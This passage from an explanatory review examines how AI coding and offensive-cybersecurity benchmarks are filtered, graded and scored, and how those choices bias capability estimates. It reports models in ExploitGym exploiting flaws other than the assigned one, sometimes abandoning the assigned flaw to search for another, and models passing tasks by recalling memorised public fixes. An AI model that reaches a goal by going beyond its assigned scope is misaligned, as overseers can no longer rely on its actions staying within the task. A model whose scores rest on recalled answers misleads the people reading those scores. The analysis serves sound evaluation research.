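Flagged tasks might be harder, so Aggarwal and Hu had an AI model loosen the tests and regraded 2,186 solutions that had failed, of which 61% now passed. When they forced the same model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% passed, so weaker grading alone explains some of the effect but probably not all. Counting the newly passing solutions as correct would add between 33 and 60 tasks to each submission's total. Aggarwal and Hu treat this as an upper bound, because a loosened test may let wrong solutions through.

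Because the faults are concentrated in long tasks, they can shorten estimated time horizons. Across all tasks, the top submissions' average success rate falls from 86% on the shortest group to 38% on fixes that take over an hour. Across the unflagged tasks, it falls only from 93% to 68%. A curve fitted to all tasks would cross 50% at a much shorter task length than one fitted to the unflagged tasks, and over-strict tests would account for part of the models' apparent difficulty with long tasks.

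### Answers in the training data

By contrast, training on public code raises scores. Every SWE-bench task comes with a fix that maintainers merged in public. That requirement gives evaluators a working test, but it also means the answer is online, where developers collect training data. OpenAI's February study used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about the tasks. For some tasks, each of the three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem.

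This knowledge helps most on the faulty tasks because it supplies details missing from their descriptions. The tests for one task in Django, a web framework, depend on a setting called "edit_only", which the description doesn't explicitly require. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the fact that Django added a setting of that name around version 4.1, and the model solved the task. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible.

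Those 31 tasks are 6.2% of the set, and the best score had risen by about the same amount over the previous six months. Models may therefore have improved a lot on sound tasks in that time, or not at all. OpenAI concluded that scores increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training, and stopped reporting them.

The top score kept rising and reached 97% by September 2026, according to *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on AI-written code. A model with that score has solved 485 tasks, including at least 67 of the 82 that OpenAI's audit counted as faulty. A likely reason is that models had seen the answers. Models may also have become better at guessing what a project's maintainers would do, and the auditors may have been too quick to call some tasks impossible. A company can't distinguish these explanations using the score alone, which is a serious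 problem if it wants to know how autonomous its model is.

OpenAI at first recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark with longer tasks, as a replacement. The leading models' scores on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited the benchmark, estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and withdrew its recommendation. Overly strict tests lowered scores on some tasks, while weak tests raised scores on others by passing incomplete fixes. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write tasks specifically for testing. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) takes that approach with 100 tasks by practising engineers, though it notes that the strongest agents' scores already cluster near the top of earlier benchmarks of this kind.

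Repairing faulty tasks leaves less room for selection than deleting them. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a cleaned version with 642 tasks, repaired or retired 480 of the original tasks. Its 23 engineers spent 404 hours ruling on suspected faults, and someone checked each repair by solving the task again without seeing the original solution.

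## Software vulnerabilities that can be reproduced in a test environment

Old security flaws can become test tasks in much the same way as the bug fixes behind SWE-bench. CyberGym contains 1,507 such vulnerabilities (mistakes in software that an attacker might use) from 188 open-source projects, and Anthropic and other developers report scores on it when they release models. To keep the tasks reliable, CyberGym includes a vulnerability only if a known input crashes the old version of the program but not the repaired one.

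### From a crash report to a task

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) takes its vulnerabilities from OSS-Fuzz, a service Google has run since 2016. OSS-Fuzz continuously tests more than 1,000 open-source projects by fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of random inputs and watching for failures.

Many of these failures would go unnoticed without a memory-error detector, or sanitizer, which adds checks to a program. These checks stop the program and report an error when it misuses memory, for instance by reading past the end of a stored list. OSS-Fuzz saves the input that caused the crash. Such an input, called a proof of concept, shows that the flaw exists but not that an attacker could do any damage with it.

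OSS-Fuzz retests a project every day until the crash disappears, so the repair should be among the changes made since the last test that crashed. Wang and colleagues searched those changes for the first version that no longer crashed, which gave them the program just before and just after the repair. GPT-4.1 then rewrote the developer's note on each repair as a description of the flaw. The median description was 24 words long.

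In the main version of the test, the model gets this description and the code from before the repair, and has to produce a proof of concept. It can send attempts to a working copy of the program and see the results. An attempt counts if it crashes the unrepaired version but not the repaired one. Checking the repaired version matters because the typical program has nearly 400,000 lines of code and may well contain other flaws, and a crash caused by one of those wouldn't show that the model could work from the description.

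Wang and colleagues accepted a task only if the input saved by OSS-Fuzz passed the same two checks. Every task therefore has a known solution, found by a fuzzing program rather than a person. CyberGym has no human baselines, so nobody can convert its scores into time horizons.

### Rebuilding old software

ARVO, a collection of rebuilt OSS-Fuzz flaws, supplied 1,368 of the tasks. Wang and colleagues collected the other 139, which are more recent, themselves.

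Rebuilding a program from 2018 is hard because it depends on other programs that have since changed. *ARVO* (Mei, Del Castillo and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of ImageMagick, an image-processing program that relies on 15 separate components. Google's reproduction tool restores the old version of the main program but combines it with current versions of the components, which are often incompatible with it. ARVO also restores the components, uses a matching operating-system environment, and replaces download addresses that have stopped working. It then checks that the program crashes before the repair and not after it, and drops the flaw if either check fails.

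Mei and colleagues tried both tools on 100 randomly chosen flaws:

| Components in the project | Flaws sampled | Rebuilt by Google's tool | Rebuilt by ARVO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47 | 27 | 41 |
| 2–4 | 29 | 10 | 19 |
| 5 or more | 24 | 0 | 21 |
| All | 100 | 37 | 81 |

An evaluator with only Google's tool would have been unable to reproduce 63% of these flaws, including every one from a project with five or more components. With ARVO, that share falls to 19%, and flaws in the most complex projects can be reproduced about as often as those in the simplest. Whether a flaw is "reproducible" therefore depends heavily on how much work goes into reproducing it, and a suite built with little effort will consist mostly of flaws from simple projects.

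ARVO has reproduced 6,138 of the 8,921 flaws in the whole collection, or 69%. Mei and colleagues attribute the difference from 81% mainly to unfinished work, since some projects take hours to compile and finding the fix requires many builds.

Mei and colleagues had already discarded 1,519 of the original 10,440 records as false. Some were simple errors. In one case, OSS-Fuzz had recorded a change that only edited a documentation file as the fix, and the flaw remained open for nearly two more years. In more than 300 cases, the newest version of the program still crashed. But the discarded records also include crashes that happen only some of the time, such as those caused by race conditions, where the outcome depends on the exact timing of two operations. Race conditions can be real security flaws, so this filter may remove real vulnerabilities as well as errors. Mei and colleagues don't report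 how many of the 1,519 records involved intermittent crashes.

In a smaller trial, Mei and colleagues sampled 144 reports of flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. For 44 of them, the main history of the code no longer contained the right version. ARVO reproduced 78 of the other 100. Two failed to build, and 20 built and ran but didn't crash, typically because of race conditions, in which the outcome depends on timing.

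None of these percentages applies to published vulnerabilities in general. Only 221 of ARVO's 6,138 flaws are linked to an entry in CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, while the US government's database tracked around 40,000 vulnerabilities in 2024. Entries in that database typically lack a triggering input and a working environment. Mei and colleagues cite an earlier team that spent over 3,600 hours trying to reproduce catalogued vulnerabilities and succeeded with 368, about ten hours per success. Nobody knows what share of all published vulnerabilities could be rebuilt with enough effort. The effect on scores of leaving out flaws that nobody has rebuilt is also unknown, because evaluators can't test a model on them.

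### What the other filters removed

Wang and colleagues then filtered the rebuilt flaws by requiring an informative description of a single flaw, confirming the crash again, and removing near-duplicates. They don't report how many candidates any of these steps removed. ARVO's current size gives a rough idea of the total. The 1,368 tasks from ARVO amount to 22% of its 6,138 flaws, or 30% if flaws with the same repair count once. This suggests that 70–78% were excluded, but that is only a guess because ARVO has grown and changed since then.

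Wang and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to judge whether each description gave enough information to locate the flaw, then audited 150 tasks that it kept and 150 that it rejected. Six of the kept tasks should have been rejected and ten of the rejected tasks should have been kept, so GPT-4.1 applied the rule fairly accurately. The rule itself may still favor flaws whose causes developers understood well, because developers probably write the clearest notes about those. It excludes a flaw whose note says only "Fix illegal memory access", even if the flaw is dangerous.

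A later suite from the same research group, *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026), does give counts. The model gets no description and has to find a flaw, prove it and repair it. The suite therefore also needed each project's own tests, to check that a repair hadn't broken anything else.

| Requirement | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Informative note about a single flaw | About half | About 1,400 |
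| Software builds and the crash behaves as expected | About 15% | About 1,200 |
| An AI agent can find, build and run the project's tests | About a third | About 800 |
| An expert accepts the tests | 26% | 615 |

These steps removed nearly four fifths of about 2,800 candidates. A surprisingly small share of those were removed for unreliability, but some of the candidates came from ARVO and CyberGym and had already been rebuilt successfully once. The suite has since grown to 920 tasks from 139 projects.

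The requirement that an AI agent can run the project's tests is unusual. It excluded projects in which the agent couldn't fix compilation problems or made overly invasive changes to the build scripts. The models being evaluated work in the same kind of environment, so this requirement may exclude software that AI agents find hard to handle, which would raise the models' scores. Shi and colleagues don't measure this effect.

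### What a crash can show

A memory-error detector can recognise many kinds of mistake, and CyberGym's tasks include 28 types of crash. Nearly all of them are memory errors in programs written in C or C++, which leave much of the memory management to the programmer. Wang and colleagues defend this focus by citing reports from Google, Microsoft and Mozilla in which memory errors make up more than 70% of high-severity vulnerabilities.

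For software like theirs, the formula for bias gives useful limits on the error in a score. Suppose CyberGym represents memory errors well and excludes the other 30% of serious flaws. A score of 83% would then be about 25 percentage points too high if the model failed on every excluded flaw, and about 5 points too low if it succeeded on all of them.

Memory-error detectors miss some flaws in web applications. Zhang, Ji and colleagues describe a flaw in Lunary, a platform for AI developers, that let one user delete another user's project because the code never checked who was allowed to do so. The deletion doesn't crash the program or corrupt its memory, so a memory-error detector doesn't flag it. These detectors also miss other logic errors and weak encryption.

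A crash-based suite also leaves out most software written in languages that prevent most memory errors, such as Python and Java. Each CyberGym task requires one input to one program, so CyberGym can't include attacks that move across several machines. Evaluators test those attacks on simulated networks.

### Suites with different acceptance rules

Zhang and colleagues built BountyBench from 40 flaws in 25 systems. Organisations had paid the finder of each flaw a reward, or bounty, of $10 to $30,485. The flaws cover nine of the ten categories on a widely used list of the main web security risks. The researchers reproduced each flaw by hand from the finder's report, wrote a program that demonstrated it, checked the repair (or wrote one), and reviewed one another's work. This much manual work is hard to repeat for a thousand flaws, and 40 tasks give imprecise scores. A score of 50% has a 95%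 margin of error of about 15 points either way.

Yan's *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals* describes CVE-Bench, another suite of 40 flaws, all officially rated as critical and found in free, open-source web applications that run on any platform. CVE-Bench therefore selects for severity, while BountyBench selects for flaws that someone considered worth paying for. OSS-Fuzz uses neither criterion, and many of its crashes may be of little use to an attacker.

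*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), from a team that overlaps with CyberGym's, tests whether a model can turn a flaw into a working attack. The model is given a proof of concept and asked to use the flaw to run code that it has no permission to run. It proves success by retrieving a hidden string, and an AI judge then checks that the model used the intended flaw.

| Suite | Tasks | Source of the flaws | Evidence needed to accept a task |
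|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 1,507 | Fuzzing | An input that crashes only the unrepaired version |
| CyberGym-E2E | 920 | Fuzzing | The same, plus working tests that cover the flawed code |
| ExploitGym | 898 | Fuzzing, code audits, human reports | An input that triggers the flaw |
| BountyBench | 40 | Paid reports | A demonstration and a repair, both checked by the team |

The team started with 403 candidates for ExploitGym's browser tasks, all with a proof of concept and a known repair. It could validate only 185, so the reliability rule removed the other 54%.

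ExploitGym is also the only one of the four that accepts tasks without a known solution, since writing 898 attacks would have been far too much work. With the software's standard defences switched off and a two-hour limit, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks (17%) and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 120 (13%). All the runs in the study, including some six-hour ones, solved 239 different tasks, and some of the rest may be impossible. Mythos Preview's two-hour success rate on the possible tasks is therefore between 17%, if all 898 are possible, and 66%, if only those 239 are. A human-success rule would have narrowed this range but removed many of the hardest tasks.

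Reproducing a crash is much easier than carrying out an attack. Mythos Preview scored 83% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce flaws. It solved only 21% of ExploitGym's 520 attack tasks on ordinary programs, most of which come from the same collection of flaws as CyberGym's. Across all of ExploitGym, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks, and it still solved 45 of these when they were repeated with standard defences on.

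### Effects in opposite directions

CyberGym gives the model a description of each flaw, which makes the task much easier than searching for an unknown one. GPT-4.1 solved about 9% of the tasks with the description and 3.5% without it. The model also receives a ready-built program that reports what each attempt did, and depthfirst's *Agent Capability Is a System Design Problem* identifies this as a source of feedback. A real attacker might first have to get the software running. Every CyberGym flaw can be made to crash the program on demand, so the model never has to handle a flaw that appears in only one run out of fifty.

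Whether the description biases the estimate depends on which attacks the estimate is meant to cover. Attackers often target computers whose owners haven't installed a published patch, and these attackers have a description of the flaw. CyberGym's descriptions are therefore realistic for this kind of attack, but they bias the score if it is read as a measure of how well a model finds new flaws.

The source of the flaws probably has the opposite effect. OSS-Fuzz can only contribute flaws that its tools have found, so a model gets no credit for finding flaws those tools miss. In CyberGym-E2E, for example, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found a flaw and produced a repair that passed the tests in 66% of tasks, but its repair also stopped the original crash in only 22%. In the other 44%, it had apparently fixed a different flaw or only part of the problem. Counting only the listed flaw would have left out two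 thirds of its successes.

Bugs that fuzzing finds may also be harder to use in an attack. In ExploitGym's browser tasks, models had more success with flaws reported by people than with those found by fuzzing. Wang, Schiller and colleagues attribute this to people tending to report more severe flaws with a clear impact, while fuzzing often finds crashes that are no use to an attacker. They don't publish the two success rates. If their explanation is right, a test suite made from fuzzing results understates how often a model could exploit the flaws that people report.

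The flaws a crash check misses may not be harder, either. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each exploited at least 40% of the flaws in BountyBench, compared with scores of 9% and 12% on CyberGym. Much of this difference must come from BountyBench supplying the finder's full report, including the steps to reproduce the flaw. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that CyberGym kept the easy flaws and dropped the hard ones.

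Nobody has measured these effects on the same set of flaws, so the net bias is unknown. In estimates of how well models find new flaws, the effect of the hints probably outweighed the other effects in 2025, when models solved few tasks even with a description. The flaws missing from the tests matter more as models improve, because tests built from fuzzing results can't measure the ability to find flaws that fuzzing misses.

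### Scores from 2025 to 2026

A full run of CyberGym cost about $3,000 per model in 2025, so Wang, Shi and colleagues also provided a random subset of 300 tasks. The best early scores come from different sets:

| Model | Score | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.9% | All 1,507 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.9% | All 1,507 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 22.0% | 300 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51% | All 1,507 |
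| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 65% | All 1,507 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 67% | All 1,507 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 83% | All 1,507 |

The last four figures are from *CyberGym*, a web summary of Anthropic's results, and are for one attempt per task. GPT-5's score on the subset has a margin of error of nearly five points either way, so it doesn't establish that GPT-5 was better than Claude Sonnet 4. That uncertainty doesn't affect the rise from 18% to 83% in less than a year, since both of those scores are from the full suite.

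That rise in CyberGym scores comes partly from testers' willingness to spend more, as well as from better models. In the original full runs, Claude Sonnet 4 was limited to 100 steps per task, with extended reasoning switched off, and cost about $2 per task. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 later reached about 28%, Anthropic credited the improvement over the original results to a more effective scaffold, according to depthfirst. On CyberGym-E2E, Claude Opus 4.6 found and repaired a flaw in 38% of tasks with a $10 cap on spending per task, and in 63% without the cap.

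Another possible cause is that the models saw these flaws and their repairs in training, since all of them are public. Wang, Shi and colleagues compared flaws disclosed before and after each model's training data ended. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did about equally well on both (11.9% and 12.5%). GPT-4.1's success rate fell from 9.7% on older flaws to 5.6% on newer ones, but with only 142 newer flaws the difference could be chance. GPT-5.2-Codex had a similar drop on CyberGym-E2E, from 21.7% to 13.0%, which was also not statistically significant. These tests make it unlikely that memorization explains most of the early scores, but they don't rule out a moderate effect, and they don't cover the models that scored above 60% on CyberGym.

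Several companies now report scores above 90% on CyberGym, according to *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1* by the security company depthfirst. The company argues that the suite is saturated, because some of the remaining failures come from inconsistencies between the description, the patch and the recorded crash. The original audit supports this, since 4% of the accepted tasks it checked lacked the information needed to find the flaw. A model that scores 95% may therefore be no better at security work than one that scores 90%.

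Saturated benchmarks can also hide differences that matter for safety. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* reports that early comparisons of GPT-5.5 with the April version of Mythos Preview relied largely on nearly saturated benchmarks, which hid how much better Mythos Preview was at developing attacks.

### Flaws that nobody had reported

Models found new vulnerabilities while Wang, Shi and colleagues were testing them on known ones. Their attempts produced 759 inputs that crashed the repaired version of a program. These inputs failed the task because they triggered something other than the repaired flaw. Of the 759, 35 also crashed the newest version. After removing duplicates and studying the causes, the team confirmed nine previously unknown flaws, which had been in the software for an average of at least 969 days.

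The team then gave GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 the current code of 431 projects supported by OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service, without any descriptions, and told them to look for flaws. GPT-4.1 found seven new flaws and GPT-5 found 22, including four that both models found, bringing the total to 34. The models had apparently found flaws that years of fuzzing had missed. This is direct evidence that the missing part of the target population exists and that models can find some of it, including models that failed at least three quarters of CyberGym's tasks.

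Wang, Shi and colleagues conclude that CyberGym is a reliable proxy for real-world ability, because the model with the higher score also found more new flaws. That is encouraging, but the comparison covers only two models. The results also don't give a success rate, since nobody knows how many undiscovered flaws the 431 projects contained. The 22 flaws GPT-5 found would be 22% of the total if there were 100, the same as its CyberGym score, but only about 1% if there were 2,000. The search also used the same kind of crash check as the benchmark, so it could hardly have revealed a missing permission check.

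Newer models use flaws other than the assigned one much more often. In ExploitGym, Mythos Preview retrieved the hidden string in 226 tasks and GPT-5.5 in 210, but the judge rejected 69 of Mythos Preview's successes and 90 of GPT-5.5's because the model had used a different flaw. In a few cases, the model had abandoned the assigned flaw as useless and searched the program for a better one. The software versions were old, so some of these other flaws may have been publicly known. But an attacker can use any flaw that works, and counting every retrieved string raises GPT-5.5's score from 13% to 23%, close to Mythos Preview's 25%.

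## Security challenges with human solving times

Nobody timed people on CyberGym's tasks, but hacking competitions routinely time people to decide who wins. Each puzzle, called a capture-the-flag challenge, is a deliberately vulnerable system with a short string, the flag, hidden inside. A team proves it has broken in by submitting the flag, and the organisers record the time.

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) tests AI systems on 40 of these challenges, taken from four competitions. In one, the target is a website that uses one-time passwords. The model gets a copy of the site's code, in which one file contains the username and password and another has a faulty check that accepts the value "true" as the one-time password. The model has to notice both mistakes and exploit them on the live site.

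### The first team to finish

Each challenge's difficulty rating is its first solve time, the time the first human team took to solve it. These times run from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes, and Zhang, Perry and colleagues used them to make sure the suite covered a wide range of difficulty.

A challenge that no team solved has no first solve time, so this method can't rate it. Every Cybench task also comes with a script that solves it, because many published challenges are impossible to build or solve. Together these requirements amount to a human-success rule, but a less strict one than METR's, which relied on a few testers per task. A competition may have hundreds of teams, so probably few challenges go unsolved, and most of those must be broken or extremely hard.

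Leaving out challenges without human solving times made little difference in 2024. The best of eight models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 7 of the 40 challenges (17.5%), and without hints no model solved a challenge that had taken the first team to solve it more than 11 minutes. Adding ten challenges that Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed would have lowered its score to 14%. The omission matters more once models solve all the included challenges, because the strongest models' scores could then differ only on the missing ones.

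A first solve time also differs from a typical expert's time because it is the fastest in a whole field, whereas METR averages the times of everyone who succeeds. If people's times vary as much as METR found, with 80% of them within a factor of 3 of the typical time, the fastest of 10 comparable competitors would need about a quarter of the typical time, the fastest of 100 about a ninth, and the fastest of 1,000 about a sixteenth. Working in teams should shorten the times further. But when a team takes the challenges one after another, its recorded time for a challenge may be long only because it started that challenge late.

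If winners were faster by the same factor on every challenge, measured horizons would be too short but their growth rate would be right. The factor probably varies, though, because more teams have the skill to solve an easy challenge than a hard one. If 1,000 teams could solve the easiest challenge and only 10 the hardest, the recorded times would be too short by a factor of 16 at the easy end and four at the hard end. The true range of solving times in Cybench would then be 7.5 doublings instead of 9.5, and models that progressed from one end to the other would seem to have improved about a quarter faster than they did.

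### Two sets of human times

Peters (2025), in *ai task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, used first solve times to build a cyber version of METR's trend. Peters combined Cybench with four easier benchmarks and found that the best models had a 50% horizon of 6 minutes, and that the horizon was doubling about every five months. METR's horizon for software tasks at the time was about ten times as long.

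Only Cybench had times from real competitors. Peters, a software engineer who paid for the study personally, estimated the other times with help from an AI model, using Cybench challenges as reference points for the other two sets of hacking challenges. An error in the Cybench times would therefore have affected nearly all the longer tasks. A reader objected that the Cybench times were those of the fastest team, and Peters agreed that this could be a significant reason for the short horizons.

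It could even explain the whole tenfold gap, since the fastest of 200 competitors would produce a gap of about that size. But Peters also gave each model only one attempt per task and at most 25 tool calls (commands or other actions) on the hardest challenges. Attacks also leave less room for mistakes than programming does, because one wrong step can ruin an attack without producing a useful error message. The study can't separate these causes.

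In *extending cyber task horizons* (2025), Peters announced plans for a larger study with professional time estimates and real software flaws, because all the long tasks in the first study had come from competitions. Lyptus Research, an AI safety organisation, published a study of this kind in 2026. It covered seven benchmarks, including CyberGym, and ten offensive-security professionals calibrated the human times for its 291 tasks, according to Clark's AI research newsletter (*Import AI 452*, 2026).

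An unsigned summary of that study, *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, gives the new range of times for each benchmark. The five that both studies used compare as follows:

| Benchmark | Kind of task | Human times in Peters's study | Human times in Lyptus's study |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyBashBench | Very short terminal commands | 1–30 seconds | 5 seconds to 5.6 minutes |
| NL2Bash | Turning instructions into commands | 4 seconds to 4 minutes | 9.5 seconds to 18.3 minutes |
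| InterCode-CTF | School-level challenges | 10 seconds to 10 minutes | 4.5–41.3 minutes |
| NYU CTF | University-level challenges | 2 minutes to 6 hours | 35.4 minutes to 6.8 hours |
| Cybench | Professional-level challenges | 2 minutes to 25 hours | 37.4 minutes to 6.3 hours |

Cybench's shortest time rose 19-fold and its longest fell to a quarter, so its range shrank from 9.5 doublings to 3.3. This change is far larger than the example with 1,000 teams would suggest. Some of it may be artificial, because the studies may not have used exactly the same challenges and experts who estimate times may avoid very short or very long answers. Still, the rise at the easy end is expected when a typical professional's time replaces the fastest team's.

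Lyptus also found a slower long-run trend, with a doubling time of 9.8 months for models since 2019, compared with Peters's five months for a similar period. The two studies disagree most about the oldest models. Peters's trend line, extended back to GPT-2 in 2019, gives a horizon of about 0.03 seconds, whereas The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports 30 seconds in Lyptus's study. For the best models of mid-2025, Lyptus's recent trend implies roughly an hour, only about ten times Peters's figure. Longer human solving times for the easiest tasks would produce this pattern, although the added benchmarks and different test settings must have contributed.

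For models since 2024, Lyptus found a doubling time of 5.7 months, and the two newest closed models in the study were above that trend, with horizons of just over three hours. So the choice of human times seems to have affected the long-run trend much more than the recent one. The opposite happened with METR's software tasks, where the long-run figure was the stable one.

### Running 35 of the 40 challenges

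A suite can also lose tasks after publication, when someone else tries to run it. Anthropic runs only 35 of Cybench's 40 challenges, "due to infrastructural constraints", according to the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (the developer's report on how it tested the model). Here the reliability rule excludes 12.5% of the tasks. Mythos Preview solved all 35 challenges in each of ten attempts, scoring 100%. On the full suite it would have scored between 87.5% and 100%.

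Challenges with many files and servers are the hardest to set up, and they may also be harder to solve. But a model that never failed in 350 attempts would probably have solved most of the five omitted challenges, so the bias is likely to be small. Fixing the grading seems to have changed scores about as much as including those challenges could. Anthropic had earlier reported a Cybench score of about 82% for Claude Opus 4.5. It then found that its grading had marked some correct flags as wrong, and the Mythos Preview card lists Opus 4.5 at 89%.

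OpenAI also uses a subset, running 34 of the 40 web applications in CVE-Bench, according to the appendix to Epoch AI's comparison of cyber benchmarks. Peters gives OpenAI's scores on this benchmark as 40% for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 80% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. If the later model did at least as well as the earlier one on the six omitted applications, the rise on the full suite was between 34 and 49 points, so the subset's 40-point rise is off by at most 9 points.

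OpenAI's other set of hacking challenges is a filtered version of NYU CTF, and the company's system cards mostly report results for the hardest tier. That filter could have a larger effect, but the published scores also depend on how many tries a model gets. OpenAI gives credit for a challenge if at least one of 12 attempts succeeds. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds in 10% of its attempts at a challenge would get credit 72% of the time. OpenAI also rebuilt the test between o3 and GPT-5, so scores before and after the change don't form a single trend.

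### Identical scores for unequal models

Anthropic's card shows its Cybench results in a chart. *Section 3*, hugobowne's summary of the card, gives the values as 89% for Claude Opus 4.5, 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 100% for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. By this measure, the last two models are equally good at hacking.

Anthropic also tested Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 on flaws in the Firefox web browser. Each model received 50 groups of crashes and had to turn one into a working attack on the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript, with some of the browser's normal defences missing. Mythos Preview gained at least partial control in 84% of attempts, and Opus 4.6 in 15%. Anthropic now considers Cybench too easy to be informative about its strongest models.

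Results on the Firefox test also depend on which tasks it includes. Almost every successful attempt relied on the same two bugs. When Anthropic removed the crashes these bugs caused, the share of attempts in which Mythos Preview gained full control fell from 72% to 4%, though it still gained at least partial control about as often as before. Opus 4.6's score halved to 8%, while Sonnet 4.6's rose from 4% to 12%, putting it ahead of Opus 4.6. Anthropic suspects that Sonnet 4.6 had been wasting time on the two bugs, which it could recognise as promising but not exploit.

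Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index to compare models despite saturated tests. The April 2026 version of Mythos Preview scored about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). Much of Mythos Preview's lead came from newer tests that no model had come close to completing. An early version of Mythos Preview had been close to GPT-5.5, so some of the people who called the two models equal were right about the version they had seen.

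Because some tasks may be impossible, the index also needs an estimate of each test's highest achievable score. Epoch AI used 95% for CyberGym and 65% for ExploitGym, whose makers estimated that 60–70% of the flaws allow the required attack. If 65% of ExploitGym's tasks are possible, Mythos Preview's two-hour success rate on those tasks was about 27%, near the bottom of the earlier range of 17% to 66%.

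### The UK institute's suite

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures cyber time horizons on a private suite of self-contained tasks, such as breaking into a web application or working out how a program functions without its source code. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that AISI timed human experts on over a third of these tasks and relies on expert estimates for the rest. AISI can therefore keep tasks in the suite without having timed a person completing them. This avoids excluding hard tasks just because human testing would be expensive, but it makes their solving times less certain.

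The longest tasks have the weakest data. Only six take eight hours or more, the longest takes 12 hours, and AISI has few timed human attempts at any of the six.

AISI reports the 80% horizon, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In November 2025 it estimated that horizons were doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, when reasoning models appeared. These rates equal 2.8-fold and 5.9-fold growth a year. If the November estimate used data from before late 2024, the later starting date explains some of the difference. Leaving out any single model moves the 4.7-month figure only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so no one model has a large effect on it. But this check doesn't test the effect of task choice, because every model's horizon comes from the same suite.

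Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were then well above even the faster trend. AISI can't tell whether they began a new trend or were a one-off jump, and its suite is too easy to measure how far above the trend they are. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them.

AISI can calculate a finite horizon for these models only by limiting each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model reads and writes. Without the limit, the models' success rates are too high. Fitting the logistic curve requires failures, which show where success begins to fall off. If a model succeeds at everything, a longer horizon always fits better, so there is no best estimate. When AISI lifted the limit, GPT-5.5 solved its sixth long task on every attempt.

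As AISI says, its figures describe what a model can do with a fairly small allowance. The limit makes models easier to compare, but the figures understate what each can do.

### Larger budgets and second chances

The token allowance matters more for newer models. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests with the company Irregular in which models could use up to 50 million tokens, or 1,000 turns, per attempt. Older models had usually got stuck early, so extra tokens mostly just raised the cost. Models from November 2025 kept solving new tasks as the budget grew, and they solved about 8% of the AISI tasks in the test only with a budget between 10 and 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points.

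The average attempt cost around $10 at the 50-million limit, so 100 tasks with ten attempts each would cost about $10,000 per model.

Because newer models gain more from extra tokens, a fixed token limit can understate both capability and how fast it is growing. It may also distort comparisons between open and closed models. AISI found that on 70 of its tasks, again with 2.5 million tokens per attempt, GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, matched the best cyber models released four months earlier. If the closed models would have gained more from a higher limit, the real lag is longer than four months.

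In Lyptus's study, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex had a 50% horizon of 3.1 hours with 2 million tokens per attempt and 10.5 hours with 10 million, as The Decoder reports. The larger token budget therefore raised the same model's horizon by 1.8 doublings, or about ten months of progress at Lyptus's recent rate.

According to the unsigned summary, Lyptus reran only the tasks the model had failed. Such a rerun can turn failures into successes but never the reverse, so some of the improvement may have come from the second try rather than the extra tokens.

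If *β* is 1 and a model's attempts at a task are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in two tries is 1 − (1 − p)², where *p* is its chance on a single try. This reaches 50% when *p* is 29%, which happens at a task length 2.4 times the original horizon. A second try with the same budget could thus have raised the horizon from 3.1 hours to 7.5. The extra tokens would then account only for the rise from 7.5 hours to 10.5, a factor of 1.4 instead of 3.4. The true effect of a second try is surely smaller, because real attempts are far from independent, as Nguyen and Fithian found on METR's tasks. The 10.5-hour figure is also an extrapolation if the longest task takes 6.8 hours, as the summary's ranges suggest.

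*Beyond Success Rate* (2026) measures the effect of a budget more cleanly by checking whether a completed attempt would already have succeeded under a lower limit, so both results come from the same attempt. Success on Cybench still rises with the budget, but the gain varies widely between models. DeepSeek v4 Pro showed almost no gain, but only because its original attempts had a low limit, which left little budget to remove. On BOTS v1, a test of defensive work, a larger budget brought no meaningful improvement. AISI likewise warns that its own results may not carry over to other fields, and cites METR's tests as a sign that they may not hold for all software engineering.

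### How a limit on attempts changes the effect of leaving out tasks

A token limit restricts how long a model can work on each task, whereas an inclusion rule determines which tasks are in the suite. In the formula for bias, an inclusion rule sets the excluded share *e*, while a token limit can lower the success rates on both kept tasks (*K*) and excluded tasks (*X*). An evaluator can lift a token limit by paying for more tokens, but spending more on a model's attempts won't show how it does on tasks that aren't in the suite.

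A strict enough token limit has much the same effect as an impossible task. If a challenge takes at least 5 million tokens to solve, every model limited to 2.5 million will fail it, however skilled it is.

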